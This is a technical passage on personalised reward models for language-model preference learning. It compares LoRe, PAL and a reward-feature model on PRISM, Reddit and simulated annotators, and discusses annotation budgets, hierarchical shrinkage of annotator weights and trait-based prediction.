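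The Reddit result comes from real people, 20 whose comparisons were used to train the model and 20 who were new. LoRe's lead over the pooled model shrank from 6.2 points with 100 comparisons per training worker to 2.4 points with 150, because the pooled model improved by more than four points and LoRe by half a point. Part of the larger lead therefore probably came from the pooled model's difficulty with a small sample, not from differences in taste.

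The largest gain, ten points over the pooled model, was on PRISM. This is surprisingly large for so few comparisons per person. LoRe learned from 643 people with an average of 3.84 comparisons each, or about 2,470 in total, although even two basis functions have 8,192 coefficients. PAL was about as accurate as LoRe for the people it had trained on, at 70.8% against 71.0%, but it fell to 59.0% for new people while LoRe stayed at 71.0%. LoRe's accuracy rose as new annotators supplied more comparisons. Giving every new annotator the average weights of the training annotators would show how much of the gain came from the new annotators' own comparisons.

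### Many annotators or many comparisons each

Barreto and colleagues analyse how to spend a fixed annotation budget. Suppose $m$ randomly chosen annotators make $n$ comparisons each. For a given reward model, let $V_w$ be the average variance of its loss within a person's comparisons, and $V_b$ the variance of its average loss between people. Both use a loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the average loss in the sample differs from the average loss in the population by at most

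$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18gm\left(\frac{V_w}{n} + V_b\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}.$$

More comparisons per person reduce only the term with $V_w$. Suppose the budget is 10,000 comparisons, $V_w = 0.04$, $V_b = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$. With 100 annotators making 100 comparisons each, the bound is 0.043. With 10,000 annotators making one each, it is 0.006. For any fixed budget, the bound is lowest when each person makes one comparison.

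That advice suits a developer who wants to measure how well a finished model predicts the population's choices, but not one who wants to learn how people differ, because single comparisons between two answers do not identify the distribution of tastes. The bound holds for one model chosen in advance. Barreto and colleagues' second result covers choosing the best of many models and adds a term for the variety of models considered. That variety grows when every annotator has separate weights.

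The model's developers tested it on simulated people who like or dislike each of 13 measurable properties of an answer, such as its length or number of adverbs. Different simulated people labelled about 61,000 training examples from the UltraFeedback dataset. The developers then adapted the model to 500 new simulated people. With 32 learned features and ten comparisons from each new person, it predicted about 70% of their choices. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which received the same ten comparisons in their prompts, did no better than chance.

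These simulated people were easier to learn from than real annotators, because they always picked the answer with the higher utility and their tastes were weighted sums of a few properties, as the model assumes. In a more realistic test, eight or ten existing reward models served as annotators, and the researchers left each out in turn. After 50 comparisons from the one left out, the reward-feature model matched or beat a pooled model in most cases. The researchers had kept only examples on which at least three of the reward models disagreed with the majority, which makes personalisation more useful than it would be on ordinary data.

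In the first experiment, Barreto and colleagues also trained a pooled model, froze all but its last layer, and refitted that layer for each new person. This did no better than the pooled model itself, and they conclude that features learned without distinguishing annotators cannot capture how people differ. This comparison is harder to interpret, though, because the last layer of a language model has far more than 32 weights, too many to fit from ten comparisons. Reducing the pooled features to 32 dimensions before refitting the layer would show whether the features or the number of weights caused the poor result.

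### Estimating a new annotator's weights

For a new annotator, both LoRe and the reward-feature model keep the reward functions fixed and fit the weights that make the annotator's comparisons most probable. This is quick, and for the reward-feature model it is an ordinary logistic regression. But neither method uses information about how common different weights are in the population, so nothing pulls a noisy estimate towards the population average.

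Suppose LoRe has two basis functions. One gives the longer of two answers an advantage of 2 points, and the other gives the shorter answer the same advantage. A new annotator picks the longer answer once. Putting all the weight on the first function maximizes the likelihood, so the model predicts an 88% chance that this person will pick the longer answer next time. If weights in the population are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the correct probability is 62%. After four longer answers in a row, about as many comparisons as PRISM provides, the model still predicts 88%, but the correct probability is 76%.

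Unrestricted weights can do worse because, with 32 features and 30 comparisons, some set of weights will usually explain every choice, and the best-fitting weights are then infinitely large. Accuracy does not reveal the problem, because multiplying all the weights by ten does not change which answer gets the higher score. But if utilities are averaged over annotators, the people with the most inflated weights would dominate the average.

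Hierarchical shrinkage fits naturally into these models. If weights in the population have mean $b$ and covariance $W$, the estimate for a new annotator becomes

$$\hat w = \arg\max_w \left[\sum_t \log\sigma(w^\top \Delta_t) + \log\phi(w \mid b, W)\right],$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' reward features in comparison $t$, and $\phi$ is now the normal density. (LoRe's weights, which must be positive and add up to one, need a different distribution.) The added term pulls the estimate hard in directions where annotators differ little and lightly where they differ a lot.

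A full covariance matrix for 32 weights has 528 distinct elements, which can feasibly be estimated with many annotators, while one for five weights has only 15. The developer should estimate $b$ and $W$ together with the training annotators' weights, as the hierarchical Bayes sampler does. Computing the variance of the fitted weights instead would count sampling noise as differences in taste, and with four comparisons per person, most of that variance could be noise.

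Salvadé and Hillel offer another way to predict the choices of people with no record. In their functional effects model, a machine-learning method such as a neural network or a set of decision trees predicts each person's taste coefficients from traits $s_n$, such as age and income:

$$V_{nj} = g_{j0}(s_n) + \sum_k g_{jk}(s_n)\,x_{njk}.$$

They object that a mixed logit must use population averages for new people. Their model gives a new person individual coefficients immediately, but it assigns the same coefficients to everyone with the same traits and never updates them from a person's own choices. For annotators, a developer could combine the two approaches by replacing the prior mean $b$ with a prediction from traits. The traits would then determine the estimate for someone who has just started, and the person's own comparisons would gradually outweigh them.
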